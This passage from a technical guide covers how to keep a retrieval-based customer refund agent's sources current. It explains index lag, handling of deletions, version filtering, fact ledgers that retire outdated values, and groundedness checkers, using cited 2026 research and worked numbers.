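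Some products let developers set a maximum lag instead of a timetable. *CREATE CORTEX SEARCH SERVICE*, documentation from the data-platform company Snowflake, describes such a setting for a search index. In *Understanding dynamic table target lag*, which covers a related product, Snowflake warns that the figure is a target and "not a guarantee", since large tables or complex queries can delay a refresh. So the retailer should measure the actual lag, for example by changing a test page and timing how long the agent takes to find the new text.

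That test would also catch a smaller delay after a sync finishes. AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* explains that new content can take a few more minutes to become searchable, depending on the database. These knowledge bases pick up changes only when a person or program starts a sync, so a developer who assumes they update themselves could leave the index unchanged for months.

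#### Skipping unchanged text

Software can refresh an index more often if it skips documents that haven't changed. It identifies them by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from each document's text. If the text changes, the hash almost certainly does too. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes this method at a scientific facility, where the amount of re-indexing work depends on the day's changes, not on the size of the collection.

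In *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 8,936 updates to ten open-source software projects. Skipping code whose hash matched the indexed version was safe in every project and saved up to 49.2% of the embedding work. The largest saving came from a project where developers often reversed their own changes. When there was only time to refresh some of the changed code, ranking it by its change history harmed search results much less than ranking it by how recently it had changed. Adding three more signals made no measurable difference.

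The hash comparison works for any text, though policy pages may change in different ways from code. The retailer should include each document's metadata, such as its dates and owner, in the hash. Otherwise, adding an end date to the old returns page would not change the hash, and the software would skip the update.

Changing the embedding model is an exception, because every document then needs a new embedding even if its text hasn't changed. The tianpan.co blog post *The RAG Freshness Problem* points out that similarity scores between embeddings from different models are meaningless. An index that mixes them can rank pages badly without producing an error message.

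#### Change notifications

Notifications can shorten the wait without constant polling. According to Microsoft's *Change feed support in Azure Blob Storage*, a log of file changes is available within minutes, and a separate event service reacts faster. The retailer's publishing system could also write each approved page straight to the index. AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* describes a way to add, update or delete a document without a separate sync.

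Notifications from other organisations' websites are much less reliable. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, checked the change signals that websites publish in sitemaps (lists of their pages for search engines). In one large dataset, fewer than one in five signals matched a real change, and more than half of the changes came without a signal. Part of the mismatch arises because a website may count a corrected typing error or a new advertisement as a change and a search engine may not.

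Notifications that miss many changes are still useful alongside a regular refresh. Suppose the retailer keeps copies of manufacturers' manuals that change every ten days on average, and refreshes them daily. The formula gives an outdated share of 4.8%. If notifications caught half of the changes and triggered an immediate refresh, only the other half would wait for the daily refresh, and the share would fall to 2.5% or less. Without the daily refresh, a missed change could stay out of the index until the next notification.

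#### Deletions

Software that detects changes may not detect deletions. Microsoft's indexing tool for Azure Storage tracks changes automatically but ignores deletions by default (*Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*), so a deleted page can remain in the search results. By contrast, an AWS sync removes deleted documents.

Microsoft's remedy is a soft delete. Staff mark the file as deleted, wait for the tool to remove its entry from the index, and then delete the file itself. The retailer has to set this up before indexing anything, because turning it on later doesn't remove earlier orphaned entries. If any exist, Microsoft suggests building a new index. Soft deletes also don't work when one file produces several index entries, so the retailer's software then has to request each deletion directly.

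A similar problem occurs when a document gets shorter. Suppose the old returns page filled 12 chunks and the corrected version fills nine. If the software only overwrites the first nine, three chunks of old rules stay in the index. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting all of a document's chunks before inserting the new ones.

### The fields each document needs

None of these methods can show whether a page is still right. For that, each document needs a small set of fields that the indexing software copies to every chunk. The two returns pages might carry these on 25 July:

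| Field | Old returns page | New returns page | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Returns policy manager | Returns policy manager | Source register |
| Version | 3 | 4 | Publishing system |
| Effective date | Three years before version 4 | Purchases from 1 June | Owner |
| End date | Purchases up to 31 May | None yet | Owner |
| Last verified | 1 June | 1 June | Owner |
| Last indexed | 25 July, 00:10 | 25 July, 00:10 | Indexing software |

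The rule has to specify what its end date applies to. The old rule covers purchases up to 31 May, but someone who bought headphones that day can return them until 30 July. If the web team had deleted the old rule on 1 June without recording it elsewhere, the agent would have had no correct answer for that customer. The text given to the model should also include the end date, since models rarely infer from a document's age that it has lapsed.

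A file's modification date can't replace these fields, because it records when the file was last saved. In Microsoft's storage service, re-saving a file's metadata without changing it updates the date. Restoring a deleted file doesn't update the date, so the indexing tool may miss the restored file. Renaming a folder can cause the same problem. The date also stays the same when the facts change but nobody edits the page, even though an agent needs a warning that the page is outdated.

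### Two limits for each source

The last two fields in the table allow separate limits for the two delays. The limit on "last indexed" controls index lag. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026) recommends measuring it from the last successful refresh rather than the last content change. An old policy may still be valid, but if the indexing software failed silently three days ago, nobody can tell which pages have changed since.

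Their main example is an agent that quotes $49.99 for a product after the price has risen to $59.99, so the company loses $10 on every sale. They propose a rule that the price table must have loaded within the past 24 hours. If it hasn't, the software withholds the data, and the agent says it has no current price.

This is a good safeguard against a stalled refresh, but it doesn't guarantee a correct price. If the table loaded 20 hours ago and the price changed 15 hours ago, the data pass the check but the agent quotes the old price of $49.99. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recognise that an agent that quotes prices may need updates in near real time.

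AWS likewise advises developers to record when each document entered the index and to flag content that exceeds a staleness threshold before the agent uses it. It lets developers choose the threshold. Checking the ingestion date won't catch a page that was already wrong when the software copied it. The old returns page would pass this check every night because the software had just copied it again.

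AWS also recommends that an agent answer from the model's own knowledge if retrieval fails, as long as it tells the user. That may be acceptable for a general question about headphones. It would be dangerous for refunds, because warning the user wouldn't recover a mistaken payment. The refund agent should pass the case to staff instead.

The limit on "last verified" covers the other delay. The owner must confirm by a set date that the document still matches the facts. The blog tianpan.co suggests limits of two weeks for technical reference pages, six months for policies, and one to two years for general overviews. Winks's *LLM Knowledge Base Freshness*, published by the data-governance company Atlan, recommends an alert when an overall freshness score falls below 85%. These figures are rules of thumb, and neither source offers evidence that they suit a particular organisation.

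A six-month review does little by itself to keep a page current. If a policy changes every 180 days on average and its owner checks the page every 180 days, rT in the freshness formula is 1 and the page is outdated 37% of the time. If the owner had last checked the old returns page on 1 March, the next review would have been at the end of August, after the refund on 25 July. The owner therefore has to update the page as part of changing the policy, and the review serves to catch any updates that were missed.

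An expiry date helps enforce the review. If the owner does not renew the page in time, the agent stops using it and sends questions about its content to staff. This will sometimes withdraw a page that is still correct, so the software should remind the owner a few weeks before the page expires. Expiry makes most sense for pages that support payments or other actions that are hard to reverse. For a page about headphone colours, an overdue review may need only a reminder.

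### Tests at each stage of the pipeline

An organisation can enforce these limits as data move towards the agent. Sharma's O'Reilly article *Your AI Agent Inherits Every Shortcut in Your Data Platform* (December 2026) describes how data teams can make testable promises about data passing between three stages, called Bronze, Silver and Gold. Information about each item's origin and permissions then travels with it into the agent's context. The article also covers deletion, freshness and checks on what agents write back, and includes a pre-launch checklist.

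The three names come from a common way of organising company data. In Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's version, Bronze holds raw data as they arrived, Silver holds validated data, and Gold holds data the organisation has certified for use. They recommend letting agents read only Gold or better and quarantining failed items for a person to review.

The retailer could write promises like these for its policy pages:

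| Stage | Promise that software can test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entering Bronze | Last night's copy includes every page on the website's list, and no deleted ones | Alert the indexing team |
| Entering Silver | Every page has an owner, a version and an effective date, and its chunks contain readable text | Quarantine the page |
| Entering Gold | The owner has verified the page within its limit, and no other page gives a different rule for the same purchases | Send both pages to the owner |

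The old returns page would have entered Bronze because it was a real page on the website, and it might have entered Silver too. The test at the Gold boundary would have stopped it, because two pages gave different return windows for purchases made since 1 June and the old one had no end date.

That last test depends on the software recognising that both pages answer the same question. The retailer can help by labelling each page in the source register with the question it covers. Verification dates also need some human checking, since an owner can renew a page without reading it. Each month, someone other than the owner could compare a few recently renewed pages with the policies that managers approved.

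## Retiring superseded facts before they are retrieved

The old returns page now has an end date in its metadata, but the refund agent's search still ranks passages by similarity and puts the old page first. The end date helps only if software acts on it before either page reaches the model.

### Why similarity can't detect an update

An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, so changing a single number has little effect on it. "You have 60 days to return an item" and "You have 30 days to return an item" differ only in the number, so their embeddings are nearly the same. "Send it back within two months" means roughly the same as the first sentence but can score as less similar to it than the second does, because it shares so few words with it.

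In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) tested whether an agent's memory could use similarity to detect when a new statement updates a stored one. Yadav, who develops the agent memory system MemStrata, labelled 98 pairs of statements by how the second related to the first.

| The second statement | Pairs | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the first | 32 | 0.80 | 0.49–1.00 |
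| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.81 | 0.53–1.00 |
| Could be merged with it | 22 | 0.94 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Is about something else | 22 | 0.48 | 0.41–0.61 |

Yadav reports an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen restatement has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair of any other kind, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Even the best cut-off, a similarity of 0.98, classified 15 pairs as restatements, and only 10 of them were.

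The paper's abstract presents 0.59 as the score for telling restatements from contradictions, but the calculation compares restatements with all the other pairs. The overlapping ranges are better evidence about contradictions. The difference between 0.80 and 0.81 suggests that no similarity threshold would separate the two, but with so few pairs and only one embedding model, it doesn't show that contradictions are generally closer than restatements.

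### A bonus for recent documents

The simplest remedy is to add the document's age to the ranking score, as the reranker in *Stale-Document Poisoning* does. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a bonus that fades with age:

score(q, d) = α × cos(q, d) + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / h)

Here α is the weight on similarity, age is the document's age in days, and h is a half-life, the number of days in which the bonus halves. The defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14. The choice of half-life makes a large difference to the refund question on 25 July:

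| Page | Similarity | Age in days | Score, h = 14 | Score, h = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old returns page | 0.84 | 1,150 | 0.588 | 0.592 |
| New returns page | 0.79 | 54 | 0.574 | 0.797 |
| Delivery page, edited the day before | 0.80 | 1 | 0.846 | 0.859 |

With the default half-life, the new policy has lost nearly all of its bonus after 54 days, and the old page still ranks above it. A half-life of 180 days puts the two returns pages in the right order, but the recently edited delivery page ranks first with either half-life. If the web team had edited three such pages that week, the new policy could still miss the top three.

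Grofsky tested how often the newest relevant item reached the top ten results. Similarity alone never managed it. The bonus helped, but the results varied a good deal between collections:

| Collection | Queries | Default settings | Best settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial security logs | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 849,579 logon records | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities | 5 | 40% | 60% |

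The artificial logs were an easy test, because entries on the same topic had almost identical embeddings and the formula only had to sort them by date. On the logon records, Grofsky chose the best settings using the same two queries used to measure success. The bonus worked only partly on the vulnerability descriptions, the most realistic of the three datasets. The newest entry on one topic ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and the strongest bonus lifted it only to 104th. That setting also reduced the share of top-ten results on the right topic from 84% to 68%.

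A bonus also cannot help if the search has already discarded the newest document. For four of the five vulnerability queries, the newest relevant entry was not among the 50 most similar, so a reranker that received only those 50 could not have found it.

Document dates can also mislead, because a page published this year may describe events from ten years ago. *NUGGETINDEX* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) added a recency penalty to a search for facts that change over time, such as who held a post in a given year. The share of relevant facts in the top 20 results fell from 50% to 0.2%.

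#### Learning the weights

An alternative to choosing the weights by hand is to train them. Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Re3*, retrieve the 50 most similar documents and rerank them with

final score = σ(α) × similarity score + (1 − σ(α)) × time-aware score

Here training sets α, and σ converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. The time-aware score takes account of two gaps. One is between the date in the question and the date in the document's text, and the other is between the document's publication date and a reference date, such as today. The table shows how often the correct document came first:

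| Task | Similarity alone | Equal weights | Re3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the year in the question | 70.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Find the newest version | 38.0% | 36.4% | 64.9% |
| Find the latest weather forecast for a given day | 10.9% | 26.8% | 74.2% |

Equal weights did slightly worse than similarity alone at finding the newest version, so a badly chosen bonus can be worse than none. Re3 did much better, but it still put another document first for about a third of those questions. It also placed the correct version in the top five less often than similarity alone did, for 76.8% of questions compared with 85.3%.

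The forecasting task resembles the refund problem more than finding the newest version does, because the question names a day and the software has to find the forecast that applies to that day.

#### Expiry as a penalty

A ranking score can also include a document's end date. In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026), similarity makes up 35% of the score, age and validity 25%, confidence in the document 25%, and links to other documents 15%. When a document expires, its validity score drops to 0.05. On 138 questions about invented company policies, this method cut the share of outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%.

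The method still leaves errors, partly because an expired document can offset its penalty through other parts of its score, such as user ratings. Each favourable rating adds 0.03 to a document's confidence. Twenty customers who liked the answer "60 days" would add 0.15 to the old returns page's final score, while its expiry puts it only about 0.06 behind the new page. If nobody had rated the new page, the old one would rank first. For a rule that decides payments, removing expired pages from the search is safer than ranking them lower.

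### Searching within one version

Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) designed VersionRAG for software manuals, where a function may work in one release and be absent from the next. The system removes the wrong versions before it ranks anything.

During indexing, a language model reads the title and version number from the first pages of each document. The software groups the versions of each document, puts them in order, and tags every chunk with its document and version. It also compares each version with the one before and stores a description of what changed. When a question arrives, a model identifies the document and version it concerns, and the search covers only chunks with those tags.

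In the original test of 100 questions, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly and ordinary RAG 58%. Only 60 of those questions depended on the version, although the paper's abstract describes them all as version-sensitive. On questions about the content of a named version, VersionRAG scored 100% and ordinary RAG 55%. A 2026 revision of the paper replaced this test with one of 869 questions, run on four newer models. VersionRAG scored 84% to 94%, depending on the model, and ordinary RAG 34% to 58%. On legislation, where an amendment often changes only a few words of a very long text, VersionRAG scored 68% to 75% and ordinary RAG 21% to 26%.

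Most of the gain comes from the version tags and the filter, which are easy to copy. When Huwiler and colleagues switched off everything else with one of the four models, accuracy was still 85.5%, compared with 94.4% for the full system.

The stored changes account for most of the remaining gain because some questions can't be answered from any single document. For example, a chunk from version 3.13 of a manual can show that an option exists in that version, but not that the option was missing from version 3.12. Without the stored changes, accuracy on such questions fell by 28 points on average. About 88% of the failures on questions about changes were confident wrong answers.

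The refund agent's customers won't ask about "version 4" of the returns policy, so the retailer's software must infer the version from the purchase date. VersionRAG doesn't convert dates into software releases, but the retailer already records which purchases each version covers. A purchase on 20 May falls under version 3, and one on 10 June falls under version 4. For the June purchase, the search leaves out the old page, however well its wording matches.

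### Closing old values in a ledger

A version filter works on documents that replace one another. It doesn't help when the 60-day rule also appears in a confirmation email, a staff note or the agent's own memory, since none of these is an earlier version of the returns page. MemStrata therefore tracks individual facts. It stores a fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "standard returns", "return window" and "60 days". For each new statement, the software takes these steps:

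1. If the statement is an exact copy of one it already holds, it drops the copy.
2. Otherwise, it extracts the subject, relation and value, and looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation.
3. If there is no such entry, it stores the new one.
4. If there is one with the same value, it treats the statement as a repeat.
5. If there is one with a different value, it closes the old entry, links it to its replacement and opens the new one.

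Searches then cover only the open entries. The comparison doesn't depend on how similar the two sentences are, but statements that don't fit the pattern go to a separate check that uses similarity and a language model. Searching took about 2.1 seconds, as with plain RAG, while methods that used a language model to rerank or verify the results took 16 to 18 seconds.

Yadav tested the rule on 90 small scenarios. Each one gave the system two sentences that differed only in one value, such as a timeout of 1,800 seconds and then 3,600, and asked for the current value. The table shows how often each system gave the old value when the instructions required an answer:

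| What changed | Scenarios | Plain RAG | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and locations in code | 30 | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration settings | 20 | 35% | 0% |
| Versions of software packages | 20 | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 20 | 35% | 0% |

Plain RAG did best on package versions, probably because a higher version number is a good clue to which one is newer.

The paper also reports accuracy of 95% to 100% for MemStrata and 20% to 43% for plain RAG when the model could decline to answer. Much of that difference comes from how often plain RAG declined. It attempted only 6 of the 20 questions about configuration settings, for example. When it had to answer, its accuracy was 63% to 85%. It is sensible for a refund agent to decline when it sees two conflicting values, but the customer still has to wait for staff.

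These results come from the developer's own paper, which tested one 7-billion-parameter model on templated sentences. The comparison also favours MemStrata, because the sentences had no dates and only MemStrata tracked the order in which they arrived. *When Old Facts Return*, an October 2026 paper by the same developer, adds competing methods that do use the order, and takes its 130 changes from real software fixes. The ledger answered 98.5% of questions correctly. Sorting the results by date scored 50.8%, and the model attempted only 72 of the questions, probably because recent statements about other subjects had displaced the relevant ones. A language model instructed to prefer recent statements scored 59.2%, slightly less than plain RAG.

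### The return window in the ledger

After the policy change on 1 June, the retailer's ledger would contain these two entries for change-of-mind returns:

| Relation | Value | First purchase date covered | Last purchase date covered | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return window | 60 days | 1 June, three years earlier | 31 May | Three years earlier; closed on 1 June |
| Return window | 30 days | 1 June | Open | 1 June |

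On 25 July, the customer asks for a refund on the headphones bought on 10 June. The software looks up the entry that covers 10 June and gives the model "30 days", but not the old value. The window closed on 10 July, so the agent declines the refund.

A ledger that returned only open entries could apply the current time limit to an earlier purchase. Suppose the customer who bought headphones on 20 May asks about them on 1 July. The open entry gives 30 days, so the agent would answer that the window closed on 19 June, but the customer has until 19 July. MemStrata as tested has this weakness because it retrieves only open entries and assumes that facts arrive in the order the events happened. It keeps the closed entries with their dates, but Yadav leaves searches for a past date to future work.

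Language models can make the same mistake without a ledger. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests them on 312 questions about German statutes and describes a recency bias, in which models prefer the newer provision even when an older one governs the case. A system that keeps old versions out of general searches therefore must not delete them. Xu's system archives replaced documents to preserve an audit trail.

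An incomplete archive is still useful for dating changes. Huwiler and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions in their collection and asked VersionRAG when particular changes had happened. It named the exact version in 20% of cases, down from 82%, but in 85% it correctly placed the change between two remaining versions.

#### Corrections that look like changes

The ledger keeps the date a rule was recorded separate from the dates the rule covers, as database designers have done since the 1980s. This matters when someone corrects an error. Suppose the return window was 30 days all along, but the new returns page first said "13 days" because of a typo, which the web team fixed on 3 June.

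Software that infers dates from a page's history could get this wrong. Zerhoudi and colleagues' system, NuggetIndex, marks a fact as expired when the page's next revision omits it. They acknowledge that it can mistake an editor's correction for a change in the world. Here it would record a 13-day window for purchases on 1 and 2 June, and the agent could refuse a refund to a customer who was entitled to one.

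The correct entry, recorded on 3 June, is 30 days for purchases from 1 June. The mistaken entry stays in the ledger, marked as an error, so that if a customer complains about an answer from 2 June, staff can see what the ledger contained that day.

### When an old value appears again

The old returns page is still on the website, and the indexing software may read it again. If the ledger treats every reading as new information, the "60 days" on that page will cause it to close the open entry, which correctly says "30 days". Skipping unchanged pages prevents most of these rereads. But when the web team corrects a typo on the old page in July, the software reads the page again and brings back the 60-day rule.

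*When Old Facts Return* measured this effect on its 130 software changes. The system received all the old statements, then all the new ones, then the old ones again. The new values remained correct throughout.

| System | Correct before the re-read | Correct after it | Old value given after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 61.5% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Results sorted by date | 50.8% | 6.9% | 73.9% |
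| Ledger | 98.5% | 10.8% | 88.5% |
| Ledger with a guard | Not reported | 97.7% | 0.8% |

The guard does not reopen a value that the ledger has already retired, so it fails when an old value becomes correct again, which sometimes happens. If the retailer went back to 60 days for purchases from 15 November to attract Christmas shoppers, the guard would keep the agent using 30 days.

No rule can determine which value is current from the values and their order alone, as the paper proves with a short argument. Suppose software sees 60 days, then 30 days, then 60 days. In one history, the third statement comes from an old page and the right answer is 30. In another, the retailer has changed its policy back and the right answer is 60. The software receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A better language model wouldn't help, because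 the input doesn't show which history occurred.

The software has to distinguish statements that report a change from those that repeat a value. At the retailer, only an entry by the returns policy manager, with a start date, should change the return window. If the indexing software finds a page that conflicts with the ledger, it can alert the manager and leave the value unchanged. Permission to change the value has to come from the manager's verified account, not from the text of a page, because an obsolete or malicious page could also be labeled a correction.

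The experiment was designed to cause the failure, so it doesn't show how often agents re-read old documents in practice. The developer also added the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same 130 cases, though neither of these limitations affects the proof.

The same paper found that even after a correct lookup, the model was less accurate when the context included the old value. When the context gave only the current value, 95.4% of answers were correct. When it also mentioned the old one, in the form "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6% and the share of answers with the old value rose from 0.8% to 14.6%. For a refund, the model should get only the policy entry that covers the purchase. If a customer asks how the policy has changed, the software can run a separate search that includes the history.

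### Rules that are true at the same time

Two different values don't always conflict. Suppose members of the retailer's loyalty scheme keep the 60-day window. If the ledger identifies a rule only by its subject and relation, the members' rule will replace the general one when the software reads it, and every customer will get 60 days.

NuggetIndex avoids this by including the scope in the key it uses to match facts:

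key = (subject, relation, scope)

The scope can be everyone, a group or a single user. The members' rule and the general rule then have different keys, so neither can retire the other. The retailer's software would look for a rule for the customer's group first and use the general one if it found none.

Regions work the same way. Huwiler and colleagues point out that filtering by one more property, such as a language or an operating system, only adds a condition to the search. Storing the changes is harder because each added property multiplies the number of neighbouring versions to compare. They did not test histories that branch, in which several versions are in force at once. If the retailer changes its policy in two countries on different dates, each country needs its own sequence of entries.

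Some relations can also have several values for the same customer. The retailer may refund to a card or as store credit, and adding the second method should not retire the first. NuggetIndex therefore marks each relation as having one value or many. When two values conflict on a single-value relation and their dates overlap, it applies these rules:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The value with the later start date has at least two independent sources | It replaces the earlier value |
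| It has only one source | NuggetIndex marks both as contested, and the prompt can present them to the model as disputed |

This protects web research from a single mistaken page, though Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that it can still fail when sources have copied each other. It suits the returns policy less well because the new rule has only one source, the approved policy, so both windows would become contested. The owner can prevent this by giving the old rule an end date of 31 May. The two periods then don't overlap, so NuggetIndex accepts each rule as valid for its own dates.

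On questions about facts that change over time, NuggetIndex raised the share of retrieved facts that were valid at the date in question from 84.0% to 93.1% and cut the share of answers with inconsistent facts from 16.1% to 7.2%. The paper's results table also shows that the share of relevant facts in the top 20 fell from 49.7% to 34.3%, even though the paper reports no loss of recall. In a separate test, removing the date filter undid most of the benefit, while treating every fact as active made no difference, so the dates evidently matter more than the status labels.

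### Facts that software fails to extract

A ledger can retire a value only if the software recognises the new statement as an update. MemStrata did so for about 97% of the template sentences, but its extraction rate fell to about 44% on a messier set of contradictions. Yadav considered that set flawed and left it out of the main results, so the 44% figure is only a rough indication of the risk. If both values stayed open after 56 of 100 updates, and the model chose the old value 35% of the time, about 20 of the 100 corresponding questions would get an outdated answer.

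Similarity matching can also cause errors at this stage. NuggetIndex treats two values as duplicates if they share at least 85% of their short character sequences. With three-character sequences, "60 days" and "30 days" share 67% and count as different. But "within 60 days of purchase with the original receipt" and its 30-day version share 88%, so the software would merge them and lose the change. Numbers should be stored in a separate field so that software can compare them exactly.

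Many changes don't fit a ledger. The 130 software changes in *When Old Facts Return* came from 707 fixes, and the extraction software rejected the other 577. Most of the rejected fixes seemed to alter how the program worked rather than a single value, although the labels behind that estimate agreed poorly with a manual check. Policies change similarly. For example, the retailer might require, for hygiene reasons, that returned headphones be unopened, which would affect many refunds without changing the 30 days.

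For such changes, the software can discard any summary it made of the old text and retrieve the current text in full. In 40 artificial cases about program logic, a model that received only an outdated summary got every answer wrong, while one that received the current source got 97.5% right.

The refund agent needs only a few exact values, such as the return window for each customer group, so the returns policy manager can enter them by hand. Software can still search emails and staff notes for statements that contradict those values, but it should send any it finds to the manager as questions and leave the ledger unchanged.

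## Checking answers against their sources

Keeping superseded rules out of the search should give the refund agent the returns policy that covers the customer's purchase, but the model can still misread it. A groundedness check can catch such mistakes before the customer sees the answer.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the agent drafts this reply about the headphones: "You bought them on 10 June and had 30 days to return them, so the window closed on 10 July. You can still exchange them in store." The agent has retrieved the order record and the current returns page, and neither mentions exchanges.

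The software splits the draft into claims, matches each claim to passages, and judges whether those passages support it:

| Claim | Matching passages | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought the headphones on 10 June | Order record | Supported |
| The customer had 30 days to return them | Returns page | Supported |
| The window closed on 10 July | Both, combined by a calculation | Supported |
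| The customer can exchange them in store | None | Unsupported |

The result of a check depends on how much text counts as one claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as ungrounded if any part is unsupported. In its *Titanic* example, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, although Winslet was in the film. Checking smaller claims shows which part is unsupported. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares a checker with a single model on news summaries. The checker corrected 15 of the model's mistakes, eight of them because reading the summary one sentence at a time isolated a wrong detail.

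Matching is harder when a passage is only partly relevant. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judge to separate passages that establish the whole claim from those that establish part of it and those that are irrelevant. One contradicted part is enough to refute a compound claim. A figure for another year doesn't by itself refute a claim about this year.

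The judge can also make up evidence for its verdict. *VERDI* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust such verdicts, therefore checks whether the wording of the judge's quotations overlaps with the source by at least 80%. Like NuggetIndex's test for duplicates, this check could treat a 60-day rule and a 30-day rule as the same, so numbers in quotations need to match exactly.

Applying the same strictness to the claims themselves can lead a checker to reject a supported claim that includes "10 July", because that date appears in neither the order record nor the returns page. Hobbs and Hinson's checker included a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

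When a claim fails, the software can block the answer, repair it or flag it for a person. Here it could delete the sentence about exchanges. If the claim about the return window had failed, deleting it would leave the customer without an answer, so the software should pass the case to staff.

### Classifiers and language-model judges

A small classifier, trained on examples of supported and unsupported claims, scores how well a passage supports a claim. An organisation can run it on its own computers. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a set of small checkers, lists cost, privacy and data security as concerns with large closed models.

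A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. It can explain its verdict, and the retailer can change the rules without retraining the model. However, each check usually costs more and takes longer. In 2026, several companies released a third kind of checker, called a decision model, which answers closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text.

The main public comparison is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets with human labels. It ranks checkers by

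balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

Guessing at random would score 50%. In November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard, and the best averaged 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines two decision models and a general-purpose frontier model, also scored 79.5%. They sell the system but have published its verdict on every claim so others can check the score.

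Models with similar scores can make different errors. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of the decision models scored 78.7% and the frontier model 79.6%. The decision model accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the frontier model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. The frontier model would therefore miss fewer unsupported claims but interrupt many more good answers.

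Results also depend on the material. The combined system scored 88% on answers written from retrieved passages, which resemble the refund agent's work. It scored only 60% on answers to experts' questions, and the leading checkers did about as badly on those. The test labels are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

### Checks from cloud providers

Organisations can also pay a cloud provider to check answers against their sources. Google Cloud offers one such service, and AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* and Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describe two others.

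| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Question, sources and answer | Answer and up to 200 source texts | Answer and sources, plus the question in question-answering tasks |
| Result | Scores for grounding and relevance | Support score from 0 to 1, citations for each claim, and optional claim scores | Grounded or ungrounded, with an optional explanation |
| Settings | Minimum scores from 0 to 0.99 | Citation threshold, 0.6 by default | Medical or general content; summaries or question answering |
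| If the answer fails | Blocks it or only reports it | Leaves the decision to the developer | Reports it or rewrites it |

An answer can get a high overall score despite containing one serious error. Google Cloud's support score is roughly the share of claims that the sources support. An answer with nine supported claims and one false one would score about 0.9 and pass a cut-off of 0.7, even if the false claim was about the return window. The retailer should therefore use the scores for individual claims.

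AWS's thresholds depend on which of the check's two versions a developer chooses. The Classic version lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, so it might mark down "the window closed on 10 July". The Standard version accepts reasoning, and AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for uses that involve reasoning. An update that doesn't specify a version resets the check to Classic, which could block good answers.

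Both designs are weak at handling conflicting sources. AWS evaluates all the sources together, and Google Cloud counts a claim as grounded if at least one source supports it. If the agent retrieved both returns pages, "60 days" could pass because the old page supports it, even though the new page contradicts it.

None of the three guides gives an error rate, so the retailer has to measure one on its own answers.

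### How many flags are right

Even a fairly accurate check raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 answers and 2% of them, or 200, are ungrounded. A checker that catches 80% finds 160 and misses 40. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 grounded answers, it adds 490 false alarms. Staff receive 650 flags, and only about a quarter are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

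where p is the share of answers that are ungrounded, s is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of grounded answers that it wrongly flags.

If staff spend three minutes on each flag, 650 flags take 32.5 hours, or about 12 minutes for each real error. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms also teach people to ignore the checker. The rates they measured would produce many more:

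| Checker | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags | Right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 5% | 650 | 160 | 40 |
| Decision model | 67.8% | 10.5% | 1,165 | 136 | 64 |
| Frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 2,148 | 159 | 41 |
| Combined system | 77.5% | 17.5% | 1,870 | 155 | 45 |

These rates come from difficult benchmark claims, and claims may be easier to check against short policy pages. But the rates are per claim, and most answers contain several claims. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) of fully grounded answers with four claims.

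A second checker can reduce the number of flags staff have to review. If it had the same error rates as the first and reviewed only the 650 flagged answers, staff would see about 153 flags, 128 of them correct. Missed errors would rise from 40 to 72. These figures assume that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic.

The same arithmetic complicates reports of how often current models make errors. The AI company Vectara has models summarise articles for its leaderboard. Its own classifier scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the leaderboard in late October 2026 showed rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest releases by Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Newer models didn't always have lower rates than older ones. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini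 2.5 Pro.

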